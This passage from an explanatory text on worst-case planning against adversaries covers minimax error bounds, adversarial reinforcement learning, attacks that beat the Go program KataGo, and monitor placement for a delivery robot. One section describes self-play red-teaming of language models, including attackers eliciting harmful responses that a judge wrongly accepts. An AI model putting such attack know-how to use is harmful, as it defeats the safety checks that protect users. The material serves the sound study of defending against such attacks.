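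The proof works back from the last stage, where the error is at most e because there are no later estimates. Suppose the estimates with k stages left are off by at most k·e. As in value iteration, averages, minimums and maximums cannot increase the largest error, so one stage earlier Fₕ(s) is within k·e of the true value. Since Uₕ(s) is within e of Fₕ(s), the total error with k + 1 stages left is at most (k + 1)·e.

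The victim cares more about what its policy will earn than about the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose it always sends the command that achieves the maximum in Fₕ(s), and let Gₕ(s) be the reward this policy actually guarantees. With k stages left, Gₕ(s) is at least Uₕ(s) − k·e. This is true when no stages are left. If it is true with k stages left, then one stage earlier the chosen command guarantees at least Fₕ(s) − k·e, because the rewards guaranteed from the next stage on fall short of their estimates by at most k·e. Since Uₕ(s) exceeds Fₕ(s) by at most e, the guarantee is at least Uₕ(s) − (k + 1)·e.

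At the first stage, the policy guarantees at least U₁(s) − H·e, and U₁(s) is at least V₁(s) − H·e. The policy's guarantee is therefore at most 2H·e below the minimax value. In the grid experiment, H is 20 and the safe score is 3. An error of 0.05 per step could lower the guarantee by up to 2 points, leaving at least 1. An error of 0.1 could lower it by up to 4, which puts the lower bound below the 0 that a robot gets by staying at the start.

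The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. In the delivery game, the true values of Bridge and Road are 2 and 5, and the robot still chooses the right first command as long as both estimates are within 1.5 of these. With slightly larger errors, it might take the short way and end up with 2 instead of 3.5, a loss of 1.5, whereas the bound allows about 6.

For endless games with a discount, Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove a similar bound on the loss of 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest change that one more exact update would make to the finished estimates. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200e. If the designers know only that each round of the calculation adds an error of up to e, the bound is much larger. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, show that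 it is then 2γe/(1 − γ)², or 19,800e at the same γ, even if the victim always picks the best command for the current estimates.

Looking further ahead reduces the loss from errors in the estimates, provided the search covers every reply the attacker could make. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true continuation value. A victim that looks one stage ahead can lose up to 2δ at each stage except the last, or 38δ over 20 stages. If it instead solves five stages exactly, uses the estimates only for what follows, and carries out the whole five-stage policy before planning again, it relies on the estimates only three times and loses at most 6δ.

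### Why a trained network offers no such bound

The proof needs a limit on the error in every state, but training a network usually reduces its average error over the states in its training data. Suppose the data contain 10,000 states, each equally often, and the network is exactly right in all but one, where it is off by 20. Its average error is 0.002. If the designers put that number into the formula for a 20-stage game, they would expect to lose at most 0.08, but an attacker that can steer the victim into the bad state may make it lose 20.

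Perolat and colleagues also derive a bound that uses average errors. It includes a factor for how much more often a pair of policies could reach a state than that state appears in the training data. In the example, the attacker can force the game into a state that appears once in 10,000 samples, so the factor can be as large as 10,000, which turns the average error of 0.002 back into 20. If the attacker can reach a state that never appears in the data, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Zhou and Wei also average the error of each learned update over a distribution of states, so their result does not limit the error in the worst state.

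Testing cannot restore the guarantee either. If a network passes a test on 10,000 random positions, designers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03 per cent of all positions. In a game the size of checkers, that could still mean more than 10¹⁷ failures. Lagoudakis and Parr concede that computing the largest error is essentially impossible for large games, and describe their bounds as more motivational than practical.

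The victim makes the problem worse by picking the command with the highest estimated guarantee, because it then tends to pick commands whose estimates are too high. An attacker that knows the network can look for these overestimates in advance.

### Training against a learned attacker

Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, can imitate the rollback formula without visiting every state. Training the victim stands in for the maximum, and training the attacker stands in for the minimum. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues made this approach popular in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained simulated robots to balance, swim and walk while a second network learned to push them off course. Training alternated between the two, with one network fixed while the other learned.

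Alternating does not always lead to the safest policy. In the table of two roads, a robot that expects a jam on the south road learns to go north. The attacker then learns to jam the north road, the robot switches to the south road, the attacker follows, and the cycle repeats. When neither side sees the other's move, the safest policy is to go north a quarter of the time, but neither side ever has a reason to stop there.

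Even if training converges, the learned attacker may miss the most harmful attack, as probably happened in Liang and colleagues' robot tests. The victim's score against this attacker is therefore only an upper limit on the score it can guarantee.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) avoids training an attacker. Its method, for attacks on observations, works out which actions small changes to the victim's input could make it choose. It then estimates the value of the worst case directly:

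Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ ranges over the actions that the attacker could induce in the next state. This is the attacker's half of rollback for a fixed policy, with a network in place of the table. The training then adjusts the policy to raise this worst-case value as well as the ordinary score. It saves the cost of a second learner, but the network's estimates of Q can still be wrong in states it has rarely seen.

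Several methods from 2026 try to make adversarial training more stable, mostly by restraining the attacker. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a strong attacker knocked a simulated walker over so often that it learned little about walking. They penalised the attacker for disturbing the walker when it was already close to falling. Over five training runs, this gave higher and steadier scores than either ignoring the risk or attacking harder in those states.

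In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) reward the attacker for the damage it does relative to the force it uses. They trained controllers to balance a single and a double pendulum, then tested them with different forces and masses. On the double pendulum, their controller performed best of all the methods compared at every force level, including one stronger than any in training, and for eight of nine combinations of masses. Its advantage was smaller on the single pendulum, which is easier to balance. They say their method has no formal guarantee of robustness.

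In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the victim is a self-driving car and the attacker controls other traffic. The attacker proposes several manoeuvres based on real driving and tends to choose those that would give the car a low score. If two equally common manoeuvres would give the car scores of 10 and 0, the attacker, at a moderate setting, picks the second 88 per cent of the time. To save computing time, the method estimates these scores by comparing each manoeuvre with paths the car has recently driven, so the estimates may miss how the car would react to the manoeuvre.

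All three methods give up part of the minimax calculation to make learning easier. An attacker that holds back when the walker is about to fall may help it learn, but a real attacker would have every reason to push then. Designers who use these methods should therefore test the finished policy against a new attacker without such restraints.

### The test from Go

The board game Go is a demanding test of this kind. Both players see the whole board, they take turns, and one side's win is the other's loss, so rollback would solve the game exactly if the table were not far too large. The best programs combine a network that estimates values with a search of promising moves, and they play far better than any human.

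Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet amateur players could beat the attacker easily. The attacker's main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo's evaluation did not reflect the danger until the stones could no longer be saved. Human experts learned to win in the same way without a computer's help.

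KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and the positions an attacker could bring about were rare in those games. Its estimates were good enough to beat any ordinary opponent but badly wrong in those positions. Its search did not make up for this, because it examines only the moves its network rates as promising. But the bound for looking several stages ahead assumes that the search covers every reply.

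Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had continued its training with hand-built positions that contained the attack. A new attacker still won about nine games in ten.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for several rounds, much as in the robot experiments. A new attacker won about four games in five.
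- They trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. An attacker again won about four games in five.

Some of the defences worked against the attacks used to train them, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples of it but not the general idea. These results are strong evidence against treating a high win rate as a guarantee. The researchers could practise without limit against a fixed program, and so can an attacker who has a copy of a deployed policy.

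### Conversations with language models

A conversation between a language model and a user who wants it to produce something harmful can also be treated as a turn-based game, with the user as attacker and the model as victim. The state is the whole dialogue so far, because an earlier message can change what a later one means. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token messages in a single turn. That is too many for a complete table or for a search that covers every reply.

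In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both sides of this game, alternately writing harmful requests and responding to them, while a separate model judges the result. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new approaches. Its attacks were 21.8 per cent more varied, by a measure of differences in meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. On one test of resistance to harmful requests, the defender did 65.5 per cent better than one trained against a fixed attacker.

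They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the defender will respond safely to every request. The proof does not show that training will reach one, and the Go experiments are a reason to doubt that several rounds of practice are enough. The judge decides what counts as safe, so an attacker may still succeed by eliciting a response that the judge wrongly accepts. Each training game consists of one request and one response, so the results provide little evidence about longer conversations, in which an attacker can use each answer to plan its next message.

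## Is the worst case the right thing to plan for?

A rollback policy has the best possible guarantee against the attacks in its feasible set, but it often earns less than the ordinary policy when nobody attacks. This loss is called the *price of robustness*. In the delivery game with Bridge and Road, the ordinary policy earns 10 without an attack and the rollback policy earns 5.2, so the price of robustness is 4.8.

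The main reason to plan for the worst case is that attackers adapt. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trained attackers by trial and error against the defenders of a simulated computer network, and in some scenarios gave them new kinds of attack. The trained attackers lowered the defenders' reward significantly more than scripted ones did, so designers who tested only against the scripted attacks would have overestimated their defenders. The rollback guarantee avoids this mistake because it is based on the actions available to the attacker and doesn't require predicting which ones the attacker will choose.

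However, planning for the worst case can make an agent perform much worse when there is no attacker. Of the 500 cautious agents that Venkatesh and colleagues trained, 268 did worse without an attacker than against any of the 21 attackers. The loss came mainly from the cautious rule for choosing actions. Without an attack, the median score was −788 with that rule, but 7.09 when the agents used the same learned values and took the action that looked best. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the cautious rule only when the agent is very unsure where it is or when its best actions have similar values.

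On other tasks, caution lowered the score only slightly. In a version of the grid with continuous positions, the cautious agents averaged 3.67 without an attack and the ordinary agents 4.08. Against an attacker that searched for harmful false positions, the cautious agents averaged 1.98 and the ordinary agents −20.75, so most designers would probably accept the small loss.

### When an attack may or may not come

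Suppose an attacker is present in the delivery game with probability p. If present, it stays for the whole game, knows the robot's policy and responds in the most harmful way. The robot cannot tell whether the attacker is there. Each policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its rewards with and without an attack. Only three of the deterministic policies are ever the best choice.

| Policy | Expected reward | Best when p is |
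|---|---|---|
| Short, then go | 10 − 30p | Below about 0.14 |
| Long, then run or back | 6.8 − 6.4p | Between about 0.14 and 0.34 |
| Long, then walk or back (rollback) | 5.2 − 1.7p | Above about 0.34 |

At p = 0.05, the rollback policy earns about 5.1 and "short, then go" earns 8.5. At p = 0.5, they earn 4.35 and −5.

In the middle range, the robot can earn even more by randomising. At p = 0.34, the best deterministic policy earns about 4.62. A robot earns about 4.75 if it takes the long way, goes back at Bridge, and at Road runs with probability 0.6 and otherwise walks. As with a hidden change, the attacker has to decide on the detour before it sees whether the robot will run or walk. The robot therefore gets 2 on average under attack, but would get only 1.64 if the attacker knew the second command in advance.

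This mixture beats every deterministic policy when p is between about 0.29 and 0.39. When p is between about 0.13 and 0.27, a robot that always runs at Road gains slightly by sending "go" at Bridge one time in 11. As before, the robot gains nothing by randomising when an attacker is certain to be present.

Designers with no estimate of p can compare the policies by *regret*, which is how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the situation that arises. "Short, then go" has a regret of 0 without an attacker and 23.5 with one. The rollback policy has regrets of 4.8 and 0, and "Long, then run or back" has regrets of 3.2 and 3.1. A designer who wants to limit regret would choose "Long, then run or back" because its largest regret is the smallest of the three, even though it is not the best policy in either situation.

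Designers might instead estimate p from experience. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes how to do this when all moves are visible. A player counts the opponent's past choices at each decision point, combines the counts with a prior guess, and plays the best reply to the resulting estimate. Against a weak opponent, this can earn much more than an equilibrium policy, and the estimate converges to the opponent's true policy if that policy never changes.

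An attacker that can wait may exploit such a rule. Suppose the robot plays once a day and estimates p as the number of days with an attack plus one, divided by the total number of days plus two. After six quiet days the estimate is 1/8, so the robot switches to "short, then go". If the attacker first strikes on the seventh day, the robot gets −20 that day and its expected total for the week is 19.2, whereas the rollback policy would have earned 34.7.

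### An attacker who gets through only some of the time

Tessler and colleagues point out that in the milder model, where the attacker takes over at each step with a fixed probability α, designers only have to choose one number instead of describing every possible disturbance. They trained a simulated hopping robot with values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, got the best results between 0.1 and 0.15, and then used 0.1 for other simulated robots. In most cases, training against this attacker gave better results than ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot.

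Exact planning could not produce that last result, because no policy can beat the ordinary optimal policy in the undisturbed game. The gain must come from the training, perhaps because the attacker makes the robot explore more. The method did worse than ordinary training on a pole-balancing task, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been too strong for the robot to learn. They tested the robots with random commands and altered body masses, so the results are little evidence of how the robots would perform against an attacker that plans ahead.

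Lee and Lee object that models of this kind suit uncertain actions better than persistent disturbances. The difference matters in the delivery game. If an attack succeeds independently with probability 0.2 at each stage, the best policy is "long, then go or run", which earns about 5.78. If one attacker is present for the whole game with probability 0.2, that policy earns only 4.72, while "long, then run or back" earns 5.52. A persistent attacker that forces the detour will also be at Bridge to exploit it, whereas an independent attack probably won't succeed a second time.

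Tessler and colleagues concede that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance, but consider it useful because it is simple and worked well in their tests. The approach seems a good model for faulty motors or a jammer with an unreliable signal. For an intruder who has either full access or none, p is the better number to estimate.

### Preparing several policies in advance

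A victim that plays many times can keep several policies and learn which one suits the current attacker. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, developed this approach for attacks on observations. Before each episode (one complete play of the game), the victim draws a policy at random. Afterwards, it divides the reward by the probability of drawing that policy, to correct for trying some policies less often than others, and adds the result to the policy's running total. Policies with higher totals become more likely to be drawn in later episodes.

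With K policies, T episodes and H stages with rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's average regret per episode is at most

2H · √(K · log K / T).

This regret is measured against the best single policy in the set. With five policies and 800 episodes, the limit on regret is about a fifth of the largest possible score. Reducing that limit to one per cent would take about 322,000 episodes. In the experiments, the victim learned much faster and found the best policy against a fixed attacker within 800 episodes.

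Liu and colleagues build the set by starting with one policy and repeatedly looking for another that no mixture of the existing ones can match against every attacker. They add the policy with the largest advantage and stop when that advantage falls below a chosen margin. Their neural-network version only approximates this search, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

They tested sets of five policies on four simulated robots. This table compares their average scores with the best result from three earlier methods.

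| Robot | No attack, five policies | No attack, best earlier method | Strongest attack, five policies | Strongest attack, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker | 6,319 | 4,178 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,095 | 6,289 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

The gain on the walker is large, but several other gains are small compared with the variation between episodes. On the half-cheetah, an earlier method did better against one of the weaker attacks. The attackers were again trained networks, so stronger attacks may exist.

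Liu and colleagues also prove that a small set of policies is not always enough. In one game with two states, two actions and H stages, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls short by at least 1/4 against some attacker. With 20 stages, 2ᴴ is more than a million. In their experiments, however, sets of at most three policies beat the earlier methods, although training took about twice as long.

A more serious objection is that the victim has to learn from its losses. If the delivery robot's set contains "short, then go", each trial of that policy on an attacked day loses 23.5 more than the rollback policy would. A low average regret is not enough if one attack can destroy the robot. Designers could leave out policies with an unacceptable worst case and let the robot choose among the rest, though this would reduce its earnings on quiet days.

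### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

*Adversarial risk analysis*, named after the 2009 paper of the same name by Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, replaces the worst-case attacker with a probability distribution over attackers. The defender may be unsure about the outcome of each attack, the attacker's aims and beliefs, and how the attacker makes decisions (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*). For example, the attacker may look for an equilibrium, follow a simple habit, or assume that the defender follows one.

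When the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, the calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the possible attackers and give each a probability.
2. Draw one attacker at random and find its best reply to each possible defence.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an attack is the best reply to a defence is the estimated probability of that attack.
4. Choose the defence with the highest expected reward.

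*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) describes this procedure as backward induction. It adds that the solution need not be an equilibrium, because the defender responds to a predicted attacker who may differ from the real one. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) also covers a longer sequence in which the defender acts again to limit the damage after a successful attack.

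Suppose the delivery robot's designers expect either the spy, who wants to photograph the parcel at Bridge, or a vandal. They give the spy a probability of 0.8 and the vandal 0.2.

| Policy | Against the spy | Against the vandal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, then go | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Long, then go or run | 9 | −10 | 5.2 |
| Long, then run or back | 5 | 0.4 | 4.08 |
| Long, then walk or back | 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

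The best choice is now "long, then go or run", which was never best when the alternative to the vandal was no attacker. The same attacker is present throughout, so where the robot ends up can be evidence of who is interfering, and the designers therefore have to compare complete policies. In a longer game, they would have to add the robot's belief about the attacker to the state.

Supporters of this approach make two main complaints about standard game theory. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object to its assumption of full and common knowledge, under which both sides know each other's aims and beliefs. This is a fair criticism of planning against an attacker with aims of its own, but it does not affect the zero-sum guarantee, which holds whatever the attacker wants or believes. The second complaint, from Banks and colleagues,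 applies directly to rollback. They say game theory tends to give "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than it assumes.

Adversarial risk analysis builds on a Bayesian approach to games whose critics include John Harsanyi. He argued in 1982 that the approach throws away useful information when the players are known to be rational. Adversarial risk analysis largely answers this by solving the attacker's own decision problem to get the probability of each possible attack. Banks and colleagues show that, when the attacker sees the defence before acting, this gives the same result as Harsanyi's equilibrium for players with private information. They admit that estimating an opponent's aims, beliefs and reasoning takes a lot of work.

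The larger problem for defence is that the probabilities may be wrong. If the chance of a vandal is really 0.5, "long, then go or run" averages −0.5, while the rollback policy averages 3.75.

In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a traveller loses by being wrong about whether there is an opponent. The traveller crosses a 6-by-6 road network. Each road subtracts from the traveller's total, and each new junction adds a reward. At every step, an opponent can cut the reward at one neighbouring junction by 30 per cent. One kind of opponent targets the best junction, and another usually targets the second best because it expects the traveller to avoid the best. The traveller starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely and updates those probabilities as rewards come in.

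Over 100 random networks, the traveller earned about 70 points without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Wrongly assuming an opponent lost the traveller nearly 5 points, and allowing for a real one gained about as much. Because the loss and gain are about equal, the precaution is worthwhile when an opponent is more likely than not. In the delivery game, the rollback policy does 4.8 worse than "short, then go" without an attacker and 23.5 better with one, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 4.8/(4.8 + 23.5), or about 0.17. However, the simulated opponents in the traveller experiment were always one of the two kinds the traveller had considered, so the experiment did not test what happens when the list of possible attackers is incomplete.

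### Choosing the feasible set

Worst-case planning also depends on the designers' judgement of what belongs in the attacker's feasible set. If they overlook the attack on "go" at Bridge, rollback chooses "short, then go" and reports a guarantee of 10, but the robot may get −20. If they wrongly assume that the attacker can also turn "back" into −20, rollback rates both commands at Bridge as equally bad, even though "back" is perfectly safe.

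Designers can examine each channel the robot depends on to decide which changes are possible and unlikely to be noticed. Banks and colleagues recommend a procedure that includes assessing which parts of the system an attacker can reach and describing the attacker's goals and knowledge. For the robot, the designers would ask who can transmit on its radio frequency, which commands the motors would accept, and how quickly an operator would notice a change. They should repeat the exercise as attackers gain new tools.

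If some entries remain doubtful, the designers can run rollback with and without them. A doubtful attack that doesn't change the policy needs no further study.

Schott and colleagues limit how far an attack can lower the reward the victim is able to earn. They take the gap between the victim's best reward without an attack and its best reward in the worst case, and allow only attacks under which some policy can still recover a chosen share of that gap. In the delivery game the two rewards are 10 and 3.5, so with a share of one half, some policy must still be able to earn at least 6.75. This keeps training from becoming hopeless, but a real attacker has no reason to respect the limit, so it is better suited to choosing training opponents than to setting the feasible set for a guarantee.

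McMahan and colleagues recommend improving detection, which can actually shrink the feasible set, and rollback can show where detection would help most. Suppose the designers can install a monitor that blocks every change at one place.

| Place monitored | Reward the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Start | 4.4 |
| Road | 5 |
| Bridge | 10 |

A log of past attacks would be a poor guide to where to put a monitor. A robot that follows the rollback policy always goes back when it reaches Bridge, and the attacker cannot interfere with that command. The log would contain interference at Start and Road but none at Bridge, even though a monitor is worth far more at Bridge than at either of the other two.

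The monitor has to stop the change in time or deter the attacker. A camera that only records might discourage the spy, who loses something by being noticed, but a vandal who doesn't mind being caught could do as much damage as before.

Even an imperfect monitor can help. If it blocks nine changes in ten at Bridge, and the attacker cannot predict which ones will get through, "go" at Bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The robot can then take the short way, and the expected reward it can guarantee doubles from 3.5 to 7. A monitor that blocks less than about 73 per cent of changes adds nothing to the guarantee, because "back" is still the better command at Bridge.
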